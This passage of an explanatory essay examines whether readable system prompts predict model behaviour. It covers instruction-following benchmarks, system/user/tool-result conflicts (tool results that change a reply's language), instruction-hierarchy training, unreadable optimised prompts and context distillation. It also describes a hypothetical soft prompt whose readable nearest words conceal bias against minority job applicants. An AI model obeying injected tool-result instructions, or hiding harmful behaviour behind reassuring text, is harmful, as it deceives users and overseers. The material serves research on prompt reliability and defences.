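Even T0++ gave some odd results. It scored 78 per cent on inference when asked "Is this grammatically correct?", about the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have said yes every time and scored 52.7 per cent. T0++ scored 48 per cent when asked "Is this French?"

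Webson and Pavlick rejected the possibility that the models were simply ignoring their prompts, because the categories differed in consistent ways. They concluded that the models were not using instructions as people do. They also thought a readable prompt could be worse than an unreadable model in one respect, because it can lead people to believe that the model has understood and followed the prompt.

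### Wrong labels and changed formats

Many prompts contain solved examples as well as instructions, and a reader would naturally assume the examples show the model which answers are right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the examples random answers, so a film review that calls the plot dull might be labeled "positive". They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested the largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the datasets. The prompts usually contained 16 examples.

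Replacing the labels on a prompt's examples with random ones lowered performance by at most about five points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In classification, MetaICL kept 92 per cent of the benefit of correct examples even when every label was wrong. GPT-J was an exception, losing nearly ten points under the same conditions, though it still did better than with no examples. The models mostly used the examples to identify the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the layout. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of several models by between 3 and 16 points.

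The third early result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts for 53 tasks. A reader would hardly notice the changes, which included writing "PASSAGE:" for "Passage:", changing the spacing between fields, and numbering options with Roman numerals. A grammar defined which formats counted as equivalent, and the wording of the labels stayed the same. For each task, the researchers drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, meaning the best format's accuracy minus the worst's.

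Sclar and colleagues found that the median spread in accuracy between prompt formats was 7.5 points across two Falcon models and LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion weights. The spread reached 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. Larger models, more examples and training on instructions did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so developers could not rely on one format for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14 per cent of the time.

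### Many rules and long conversations

These three studies used models that are now several years old, and most of the models had little or no training in following instructions. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 measure how many of the rules in a prompt a model follows, which is a more practical question.

System prompts can contain many rules. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built on instructions from real agent applications, found that these average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. The best model fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions, according to Kutomanov's review *Instruction Capacity* (2026). A model can score this low and still keep most of the rules. If it kept each of twelve rules 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all twelve only 28 per cent of the time. The prompt is therefore a much more reliable guide to whether the model kept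 one particular rule than to whether it kept them all.

Stronger models also fail to follow all their rules when the list is much longer. Kutomanov's review describes IFScale, a test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily from the start. Most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 words on the list, the models missed the later ones noticeably more often. In another study in the review, by Eliav, nearly every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule once there were 80, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message.

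GPT-5 did better on AdvancedIF, a test closer to ordinary use. The test consists of 1,645 expert-written conversations, some with requirements in the system prompt, and an answer passes only if it meets every one of up to 20 criteria. GPT-5 passed 77.9 per cent in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering.

Models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, takes constraints from real conversations and checks whether models follow them over 50 turns. Compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11 per cent from the first turn to the last. With several constraints, it fell by more than 38 per cent, although the prompt still contained all of them. Repeating an instruction often helps, even though the second copy gives a human reader no new information. In a 2026 study by Mittal, in which models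 had to meet formatting requirements while doing another task, restating the instruction at the end of the prompt in many cases restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent.

SEQUOR and AdvancedIF probably overestimate how well models follow instructions, because each uses another language model as the judge. When Harada and colleagues tested prompts with ten instructions, a judge model found that 65.7 per cent of answers followed all ten, but a program that checked each instruction found that 21.3 per cent did.

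Two recent results come closer to the original substitution tests. Dong and colleagues, also in Kutomanov's review, gave models several close variants of each task, some paraphrased and some with a distracting addition, and credited a model only if it solved them all. Scores were as much as 61.8 per cent lower than on the usual measure. GPT-5, the most robust model, lost 18.3 per cent. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested deletion by removing a system prompt that set out the requirements of a task lasting many turns. Gemini 3 Pro declined the most of the models tested, as one would expect if it had been relying on the text, while Llama 4 improved.

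### When the user contradicts the system prompt

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how models handle contradictory instructions. The three researchers, who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations and ran every case five times. In 499 cases, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. Some of these conflicts are obvious and others are easy to miss, as when the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". In another 1,824 cases, the conflicting instruction comes from a tool result, such as an email or web page that the model reads while carrying out the user's task.

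The table shows how often, in per cent, six of the models kept to the higher-ranked instruction, along with the mean for all 32.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

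The averages combine rules that models followed at very different rates. Models told to keep to permitted topics did so 97.1 per cent of the time. They followed a ban on one named tool in 89.5 per cent of cases but a ban on all tools in only 53.2 per cent, although the total ban is, if anything, easier for a person to understand. When a tool result told them to change the language of the reply, they resisted in 45.9 per cent of cases. A web page could therefore quite easily change the language of the travel assistant's answers on many of these models, though not on Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every conflicting instruction in a tool result.

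Wording also had a large effect, even between system prompts that a reader would take to ask for nearly the same thing. On requests that openly challenged a rule, the models kept to a plainly stated rule 78.3 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override the rule and ruled out tricks such as encoding the forbidden content, the figure rose to 93.2 per cent. A third version added a scripted refusal, and the average fell to 85.0 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because a model now had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule, and McCauley and colleagues do not claim that models broke the original rule more often.

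These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the early work, that models get little from the meaning of an instruction. In the inference experiments, a model could guess the task from two sentences and a pair of answer words, but no model could guess from a user's message that the system prompt bans the word "example". Kutomanov's own experiment used rules that were arbitrary by design. Each rule required GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Over 642,430 chances to apply a rule, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules at once while making the right replacement 95 per cent of the time, which it could not have done without using their content.

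The results from Dong and colleagues and the three versions of HiddenLayer's rules show that the finding about wording has lasted better. Neither group repeated the formatting experiment, so their figures don't measure how much the old spreads of 7 or 8 points have shrunk. *IH-Benchmark* and the studies in Kutomanov's review also don't establish whether wrong labels would affect current models as little as they affected GPT-3. Current models respond to the content of instructions, but unevenly. *FireBench* (2026) tested 11 leading models on the kind of precise instructions that businesses use and found that all of them were inconsistent across categories of instruction, although reasoning models generally did better than versions without reasoning.

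### Training a model to rank its instructions

The models at the top of HiddenLayer's table score high because developers train them to rank instructions by source, not simply because they are large. The training is similar to a scheme that Wallace and colleagues set out, called the instruction hierarchy. The software marks each block of text in the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool. A developer can then gather conversations in which two sources conflict, and either fine-tune the model on answers that follow the higher-ranked source or reward such answers. McCauley and colleagues also mention training models to ignore instructions inside data, and adding a signal of each token's source to the model's input.

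Training a model to follow its system prompt over conflicting user messages makes the prompt a better predictor of the model's behavior, because text the reader hasn't seen has less influence. Suppose a model follows whichever instruction comes last. Someone who has read "Answer in French" in the system prompt can't tell what language the model used in a given conversation, because the user may have asked for English. If the model has instead been trained to follow the system prompt in 95 out of 100 such conflicts, the reader can predict French with some confidence without seeing the user's messages.

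However, this prediction depends on how the model was trained. The same sentence in the same place would predict GPT 5.4's behaviour well but Qwen 3 235B's poorly, and a reader couldn't tell this from the sentence alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found even wider variation among eight instruction-tuned models. Some favoured the system prompt, others favoured the user, and for a third group the source of an instruction made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models were more influenced by the system prompt.

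The researchers also looked inside one of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B, which usually sided with the user. They could use the values it computes before answering to predict whether it would obey the system prompt or the user. By shifting those values in a suitable direction, without changing the text, they raised the rate at which the model obeyed the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. The experiment covered one model and four conflicts over matters such as format and style, so the result may not apply to conflicts about safety. But it does show that a model's choice between two readable instructions can depend on something not written in either of them.

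A reader who understands every word of a prompt still cannot predict what the model will do without knowing how its weights settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's published ranking does not provide that knowledge, and tests cover only the kinds of conflict that their designers thought to include. Later fine-tuning could also weaken the model's adherence to the ranking without any change to the prompt, so the tests would need repeating. Prompts are still easier to read than weights, because a developer who has measured how a model handles conflicts can apply the result to many prompts. But part of what makes prompts useful to a reader comes from fine-tuning, whose results are harder to read.

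### A disobeyed instruction as evidence of intent

The experiments on obedience test whether a prompt predicts behaviour, but they have little bearing on whether it reveals the developer's intent, which Neumann and colleagues treat as a separate assumption. If a model obeys a ban on all tool calls only half the time, the ban is still clear evidence that the developer did not want any. Readers infer this from the text, whatever the model does, just as a speed limit shows what the authorities want even on a road where most people drive too fast.

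A system prompt is useful evidence after something has gone wrong. If an assistant reveals a customer's address and its prompt forbids that, the model failed to follow a proper instruction. If the prompt asked for the disclosure, whoever wrote it is at fault. The assistant's answers alone wouldn't be enough to tell these cases apart. Rules that require companies to disclose their prompts can therefore help people assign fault even when models don't follow them.

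The reply is persuasive for instructions that somebody wrote to say what they wanted, but prompts also contain text that is there because it worked. Papers in the review by Neumann and colleagues describe prompt writing as largely trial and error, and computers sometimes write prompts that no person would. A developer who found that a remark about bonito flakes raised accuracy might well keep it, and a later reader would find no intention behind it. The clauses that raised compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent in HiddenLayer's tests are a milder case. They express no new wish about how the assistant should behave, and a developer adds them mostly because of how easily users can talk the model out of the rule.

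What a system prompt leaves out is harder to interpret than what it includes. A developer who wants polite answers will probably not ask for them if the model is already polite, so a prompt that doesn't mention politeness does not show that the developer was indifferent to it. A new version of the model could then be rude without breaking any instruction in the prompt.

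## Prompts found by optimisation that people cannot read

A developer can use a program to search for the prompt that makes a model do a task best, much as training searches for better weights. The search does not favour words that a person would understand, so the prompts it finds are usually a jumble. People can read the misleading templates in Webson and Pavlick's experiments because a person wrote them.

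### Searching for tokens

Suppose the rail company wants to find the five tokens that, placed before each of a thousand English questions, make good French answers most probable. A vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens gives 10²⁵ possible sequences, far too many to try. The program also can't change a token slightly to see whether the loss falls, as training does with a weight, because a vocabulary has nothing halfway between two tokens.

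AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets round this by working with embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. The gradient measures how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly in any direction, which gives a rough estimate of which other tokens would do better in that position. AutoPrompt adds several arbitrary tokens to the prompt, then swaps in the replacements that most raise the probability of the right answer. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) uses a successor called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which lists promising replacements for every position, computes the actual loss for a random selection of them, and keeps the best prompt for the next round.

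RLPrompt uses reward-based fine-tuning to train one language model to write prompts for another, whose weights stay fixed. It freezes most of the prompt-writing model, adds a small trainable network just before the output, and rewards prompts according to how accurately the other model does the task with them.

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that both methods tend to produce tokens unrelated to the task, some of them rare in ordinary text. Researchers first hoped that such prompts would replace handwritten ones in tasks like extracting facts from a model. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls that goal "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond well to plain language. Unreadable prompts are still useful as evidence of how much a prompt can do without making sense to people.

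### Training vectors in place of words

Soft-prompt training adjusts vectors directly instead of choosing tokens. Lester and colleagues put trainable vectors, each the same length as a token's embedding, before the embedded question. They trained these vectors to reduce the loss on the correct answer and kept the model's weights fixed. In their largest model, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480. With 100 vectors, this model did as well on a set of eight language-understanding tasks as it did with all its weights fine-tuned. Smaller models did worse with soft prompts than with full fine-tuning.

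A soft prompt is a set of numbers fitted to data, like an adapter, but it sits where words would normally go. One way to try to translate it is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues tried this and found that the words closest to a single vector were often related. One vector lay near "Technology", "technologies" and "technological", another near "entirely", "completely" and "totally". The words closest to random vectors were not related in this way. Words for the permitted answers also appeared among the closest words, even when training had started from random vectors.

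However, the nearest words made little sense when read in order. For prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". About a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science, so the vectors may have prepared the model for that subject. A reader could guess roughly what the questions were about from these words, but not what task the model had to perform.

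Patel and colleagues trained 100-vector prompts on the same dataset with T5-small, a much smaller model. The tokens nearest to the vectors were largely Romanian words and fragments, with "yes" scattered among them. The best soft prompt scored 62 per cent. PEZ, a search method that keeps moving its vectors back to real tokens, scored 38 per cent, the same as no prompt. The two scores add up to 100, as they would if the model always answered yes with one prompt and always no with the other. If that happened, the "yes" tokens fairly summarised what the soft prompt had learned, and the comparison shows little about either method.

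### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far the nearest words can stray from the task. They proposed that for any task and any text, there is a soft prompt that does the task almost as well as the best one while its nearest words spell out that text. To find such prompts, they trained the vectors on two goals at once:

loss on the task + γ × distance from the chosen text

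The distance is the average squared gap between each vector and the embedding of the corresponding word in the chosen text. γ sets how much this distance counts, and a value of 0.01 worked well throughout. Khashabi and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, five classification tasks and 62 texts. Of the texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection.

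One of the resulting soft prompts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another, whose nearest words were a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits, graded film reviews on a five-point scale with 50.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as prompts trained without any chosen text. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text with an overlap score of at least 94 out of 100, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent or less on average. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5 per cent whether the chosen text correctly described the task or was irrelevant to it.

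This is partly because each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, all of which translate back to it. The model receives the vector itself, not the word, and small differences between vectors in the same region can grow as they pass through its layers. On the task where Khashabi and colleagues varied the model's size, disguising a prompt reduced accuracy by 1.2 per cent with the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2 per cent with the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap score stayed below 60.

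Khashabi and colleagues deliberately made soft prompts whose nearest words did not match the task, so their results do not show that ordinary soft prompts have misleading neighbours. Lester and colleagues found neighbours that were vague but mostly relevant. However, someone could use a mismatch to deceive people. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows customers the prompt's nearest words, which describe a fair assessment, but the prompt makes the model rank applicants from a minority group lower. Customers who tested it on a few applications might not notice the bias, and the words would reassure them.

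### Evil twins

A soft prompt has to be translated before anyone can read it at all. The strings that Melamed and colleagues studied are made of ordinary tokens, so a log can store them exactly. They took a readable prompt, which they called the ground truth, and looked for an unreadable one that made the model behave in the same way. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two prompts give to the same answers. Writing p* for the original prompt and p for its replacement, it is

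KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [ log P(y | p*) − log P(y | p) ]

where the average runs over answers y that the model gives to the original. It is zero only if the two prompts give every answer the same probability. Melamed and colleagues drew 100 answers for each original prompt and searched for the tokens that made those answers most probable, which comes to the same thing as making the divergence small.

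For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, given the 100 answers and asked for a prompt that could have produced them, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable under the garbled string and about 270 million times less probable under GPT-4's question.

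The comparison makes the readable version look worse than it is. GPT-4 dropped the request for two ways and added a garden, so a person would also expect different answers. The garbled string is also partly readable, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". Across 100 prompts run on Vicuna, a model with seven billion weights, the search beat GPT-4's reconstruction 92 per cent of the time when it started from that reconstruction and 54 per cent of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

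Both the recognisable words and the odd fragments in garbled prompts affect the model's behaviour. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, which generally changed the model's behaviour more in the garbled prompts than in the originals. The effect of token order varied by model family. Shuffling the tokens did less damage to the garbled prompts than to the originals in some families, but more in Mistral's.

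The strings also worked on models that were not used in the search. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's strings to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. GPT-4 gave the top mark to 75 per cent of replies from Gemini Pro, 62 per cent from GPT-4 and 36 per cent from Claude 3 Haiku. These marks are a looser test than the divergence. A reply about aerating soil could earn the top mark because the model responded to those two words in the string, even if the rest of the string had no effect.

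Someone who found the garbled string in a log would get only a rough idea of the request. Melamed and colleagues tried to make such strings more readable by penalising improbable text, which made them more fluent but worse at imitating the original prompts. Limiting the search to tokens found in English writing removed many of the special characters without significantly changing how well the strings imitated the originals.

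### Faithfulness and scrutability

Patel and colleagues distinguish two properties that a readable version of a soft prompt should have. Faithfulness means that the words capture what the vectors do, and scrutability means that a person can understand the words.

They give three ways to measure faithfulness. Take a soft prompt of L vectors, v₁ to v_L, and let wᵢ be the token whose embedding e(wᵢ) is nearest to vᵢ. The simplest measure is the average squared distance between the vectors and those embeddings:

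(1/L) × Σ D(e(wᵢ), vᵢ)²

Another compares the model's outputs. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Writing s for the scores with the vectors in place, s′ for the scores with the words in place and V for the size of the vocabulary, the measure averages the squared differences over all V tokens at each of L positions in the answer:

(1/L) × Σᵢ (1/V) × Σⱼ (sⱼᵢ − s′ⱼᵢ)²

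The last measure is the difference in task performance, | A(v) − A(w) |, where A might be accuracy. Text counts as faithful if it has a low value on any of the three measures, but the measures can give different results. Khashabi and colleagues trained their vectors to lie close to irrelevant text, so that text would count as faithful by the distance measure even though it does not describe the task. The measures based on outputs and performance are less prone to this error.

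For scrutability, Patel and colleagues use perplexity, a rough measure of how natural a text is. They compute it with GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If GPT2-XL gives each token of a prompt a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Lower values mean more predictable text.

A prompt made of real tokens is at zero distance from its own words, so it is automatically faithful and only its scrutability is in doubt. Patel and colleagues therefore added a reward for low perplexity to RLPrompt, which produces real tokens. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and guessing would be right half the time. The table shows their results for five-token prompts.

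| Weight on natural text | Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

With no reward for natural text, RLPrompt found a string that contains no words about films or opinions but gets 81 per cent of the reviews right. Adding a small reward for natural text lowered accuracy by ten points and produced another list of computing terms. The new words appear together more often, but nobody could work out the task from them. When the reward measured only naturalness, the prompt was still no clearer, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing, as expected when the reward no longer depends on the reviews.

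With the small reward, one of the 15-token prompts repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State". With naturalness alone, another was "Options" followed by a long run of "Info". A language model gives a word a higher probability once it has appeared several times, so repetition is an easy way to lower perplexity. The program therefore found text that was easy to predict but made little sense. On another task, changing the style of restaurant and shop reviews, the reward made individual words easier to recognise but lowered the content score by about 10 per cent, and the prompts as a whole were still incoherent.

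All these experiments used small, old models. The one that classified the reviews was DistilGPT2, a cut-down version of the smallest GPT-2, which had no training in following instructions. A model like that might gain little from "Decide whether this review is positive" and a lot from a string that happens to work. A current model would probably do well with the plain sentence, so requiring readable prompts would reduce its accuracy less. The ten-point loss is therefore poor evidence of how much accuracy would be lost today, but the problem with perplexity does not depend on which model does the task.

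### Having a model describe the vectors

A developer can have the model describe the soft prompt as a whole instead of looking up one word per vector. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) does this with a method called InSPEcT, which runs the model on the soft prompt, copies the vectors that one layer produces from it, and inserts them into a separate run of the same model. The text in that second run lists several tasks, each with a short description and its possible answers, and ends with placeholders where the copied vectors go. The model then continues the list, ideally by describing the task that the soft prompt was trained on.

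Two Llama models, with seven and eight billion weights, could often describe the task a soft prompt had been trained for. From a prompt trained on film reviews, the model produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, and Ramati and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the results because both its accuracy and its descriptions were poor. This makes the method less useful for finding faults, since a developer most needs a description when a soft prompt works badly.

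Ramati and colleagues also used their method to look for biases. Datasets for natural language inference, the task in Webson and Pavlick's experiments, contain accidental clues, such as negative words that happen to go with a particular answer. They trained ten soft prompts on one of these datasets and had the model name the features it used. When a clue word appeared in the description, the model also tended to give the associated answer too often. For instance, if the second sentence follows from the first in 65 per cent of the examples containing "outside", a model that gives that answer for 70 per cent of them has a bias of five percentage points. The nearest words in earlier studies did not reveal such biases. The result is a correlation, however, and they did not check whether removing a clue from the soft prompt would remove the bias.

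InSPEcT is also sensitive to which layer the vectors come from and which layer they go into. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 combinations, most of which produce nonsense. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, avoided searching through these combinations by training a translator. They trained a soft prompt on each of 539 varied language tasks that had written instructions and examples, then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to produce each task's instructions from its soft prompt.

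The translator's descriptions were in fluent English and often roughly right. Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether they were faithful by using them as prompts for tasks that were new to the translator. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.7. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, which is 32 per cent of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13 per cent for InSPEcT's descriptions.

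Most of the loss may come from the limits of task descriptions rather than from the translator. Human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training set, and the translations came close to them on the new tasks. If an accurate description of the task does so much worse than the vectors, the vectors must contain much that the description leaves out, such as the exact wording and format of the expected answers. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator states what the task is but not how the model does it, because its training examples only described tasks. It would therefore be unlikely to reveal that a soft prompt for ranking job applicants made the model mark some of them down.

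Its mistakes are also harder to spot than gibberish, because they can look plausible to someone who sees only the text. Given a soft prompt trained to grade film reviews on five levels, it instead wrote clear instructions for sorting messages into invitations, calls to share a post, and other information.

### BayesPrompt

Nando Tezoh and colleagues blame unreadable prompts on the question that the search programs are answering. Most of the programs look for the prompt q that makes an answer a as probable as possible. Many different prompts can do that, and very few of them are sentences, so the problem is what mathematicians call ill-posed. BayesPrompt adds the probability of the prompt itself, so that the program minimises

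−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

As an invented example, suppose a garbled question gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, but the model would produce that question only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. A normal question gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and the model would produce it once in 10¹² attempts. The old rule ranks the garbled question higher because it uses only the probability of the answer. The new rule multiplies that by the probability of the question, which gives the normal question a far higher score.

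The program samples prompts, drawing those with a higher combined probability more often, rather than searching only for the best one. It begins with a question from a second model, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained on reversed text so that it could work back from an answer. It then replaces, inserts or deletes tokens at random. After correcting for how likely it was to propose each change, it always accepts those that raise the combined probability enough and accepts others only some of the time.

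In a test on 371 question-answer pairs with a one-billion-weight Llama model, Greedy Coordinate Gradient found gibberish strings that made the answers more probable than the real questions did. BayesPrompt's questions made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did, but they were more fluent than any other method's. When a language model judged which method's question would most naturally lead to the answer, it selected BayesPrompt's in 329 of the 371 cases.

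The missing term is only part of the explanation. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient with the term for P(q) included, and it still produced mostly nonsense from a random start. It came close to BayesPrompt only when it started with a question from the reversed model. The starting point therefore seems to matter as much as the formula, which may partly explain why rewards for natural text helped Patel and colleagues so little.

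Even a fluent reconstruction may not match the original question. BayesPrompt produced a question about an award for the world's best men's player in 2018 for the answer "Roger Federer", when the original was about Wimbledon singles titles. It produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?" when the original asked for the names of the two sides in the First World War. Many questions have the same answer, and adding P(q) favours the ones people are likely to ask rather than the one that was asked. For a reader who wants to know what a developer intended, a plausible reconstruction could be more misleading than an obviously garbled one.

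### Optimisers that write in ordinary language

A program can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the prompt in ordinary language. GEPA (2025) and similar optimisers have a language model rewrite the prompt. The model is given cases where the current prompt failed, writes down possible causes, and proposes a revised version. The program tests the revisions on labelled examples, keeps the best and repeats the process.

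Prompts from such optimisers are much easier to read than AutoPrompt's strings because each sentence means something, but the whole prompt can still be hard to follow. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) report in *Promptimizer* that these optimisers tend to make long, opaque changes because they respond to a few errors at a time without looking for a pattern. A single revision may alter sentences throughout the prompt to fix several unrelated problems. Some optimisers also overfit, turning each mistake into another example in the prompt.

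Wang and colleagues built a more constrained optimiser for people who want to filter social media comments. Each prompt has a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what to let through, and four examples. When the filter makes a mistake, the program finds the rule most closely related to the mistake and proposes edits to that rule only, and the user chooses among them. In an experiment, all 16 participants preferred this to a fully automatic optimiser for revising their filters. They also found its changes significantly easier to understand, and the filters performed about as well.

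That suggests a developer can make optimised prompts clearer without losing accuracy, at least for filters like these. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by rejecting unreadable prompts, because both optimisers wrote in English. Also, if a fully automatic optimiser adds a rule because it fixes three errors, the rule may read exactly like a policy that someone chose. In Promptimizer, the user has at least seen and approved the rule.

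## How a prompt and a weight change can have the same effect

A developer can train the effect of a working prompt into a model's weights and then delete the prompt. If the training succeeds, the model behaves as before, but someone who inspects its prompt will not find the instruction. Researchers have also shown that, for any given prompt and question, they can calculate a weight change that would lead to the same answer without the prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning are therefore more alike inside the model than they appear.

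### Training a prompt into the weights

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes a 4,600-word prompt that two Anthropic researchers wrote to turn a plain language model into a helpful assistant. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. It worked, but it took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once, and processing it used computing time and memory.

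Fine-tuning the model on the text of the conversations does not have the same effect as prompting it with them. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a counting example. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to expect more texts like it, so it does not expect 64 at the start of a new text, although it catches on to the counting if the sequence continues.

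They therefore trained the model to imitate its own prompted behaviour, a method they named context distillation. Let θ₀ be the original weights and s the prompt. Training looks for new weights θ that make

KL( p_θ₀(y | x, s) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

as small as possible on average over many queries x. Melamed and colleagues used the same divergence to compare two prompts. Here it compares the original model with the prompt to the new model without it.

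Suppose the first word of a reply can only be "Il" or "It". With the instruction "Answer in French", the original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Without it, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training raises the probability of "Il" without the instruction to 0.7, the divergence falls to about 0.03. The model in training never receives the instruction, which affects only the probabilities it has to match.

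Askell and colleagues found that distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of their tests, including one for toxic language. People who compared the two versions in conversation preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, found a clearer drop in performance after distillation. They tested an 11-billion-weight version of T5 on ten language tasks and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. The model scored 43.4 with a task description and four examples in its prompt. Given only the raw input, it scored 9.0, because it had no way to tell what the task was. After distillation, it scored 34.7 on the raw input, keeping about three quarters of the gain from the prompt while processing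 11.1 times fewer tokens.

Snell and colleagues also had the model add eight-digit numbers step by step, then used distillation to train it to give the sum directly. A transcript from the trained model contains neither the instruction to work in steps nor the steps themselves.

More recent versions change which answers the model trains on. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) recommends distilling over many queries, because the training signal from a single query is less robust. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes the answers itself, without the prompt. Training then brings the probabilities it assigns to those answers closer to the prompted model's.

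In context distillation, the deleted prompt is a short, readable description of the weight change. The prompt specifies what the training aimed for, and a gap like the one between 34.7 and 43.4 shows how far the result fell short. But the weights don't preserve the prompt's text, so the description is lost unless the developer keeps it or someone can recover it from the training data, as Hu and colleagues try to do for subliminal learning.

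### A weight change for any prompt

Most language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector. A small network then multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W and processes the result further. Earlier text can affect this network only by changing the vector that enters it.

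Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use this fact to turn a prompt into a weight change. Let a be the vector that enters the network when the instruction is absent, and a′ the vector when it is present. The instruction changes the product from Wa to Wa′. To get the same product without the instruction, the matrix needs an addition ΔW such that

W a′ = (W + ΔW) a

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W(a′ − a). One matrix that satisfies this is

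ΔW = W(a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a produces aᵀa, which equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. The formula works for any a that isn't zero.

For example, take W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). With the instruction, the product is Wa′ = (3, 1). The difference a′ − a is (0, 1), and W turns it into (2, 1). Since ‖a‖² is 1, the formula gives

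ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]]

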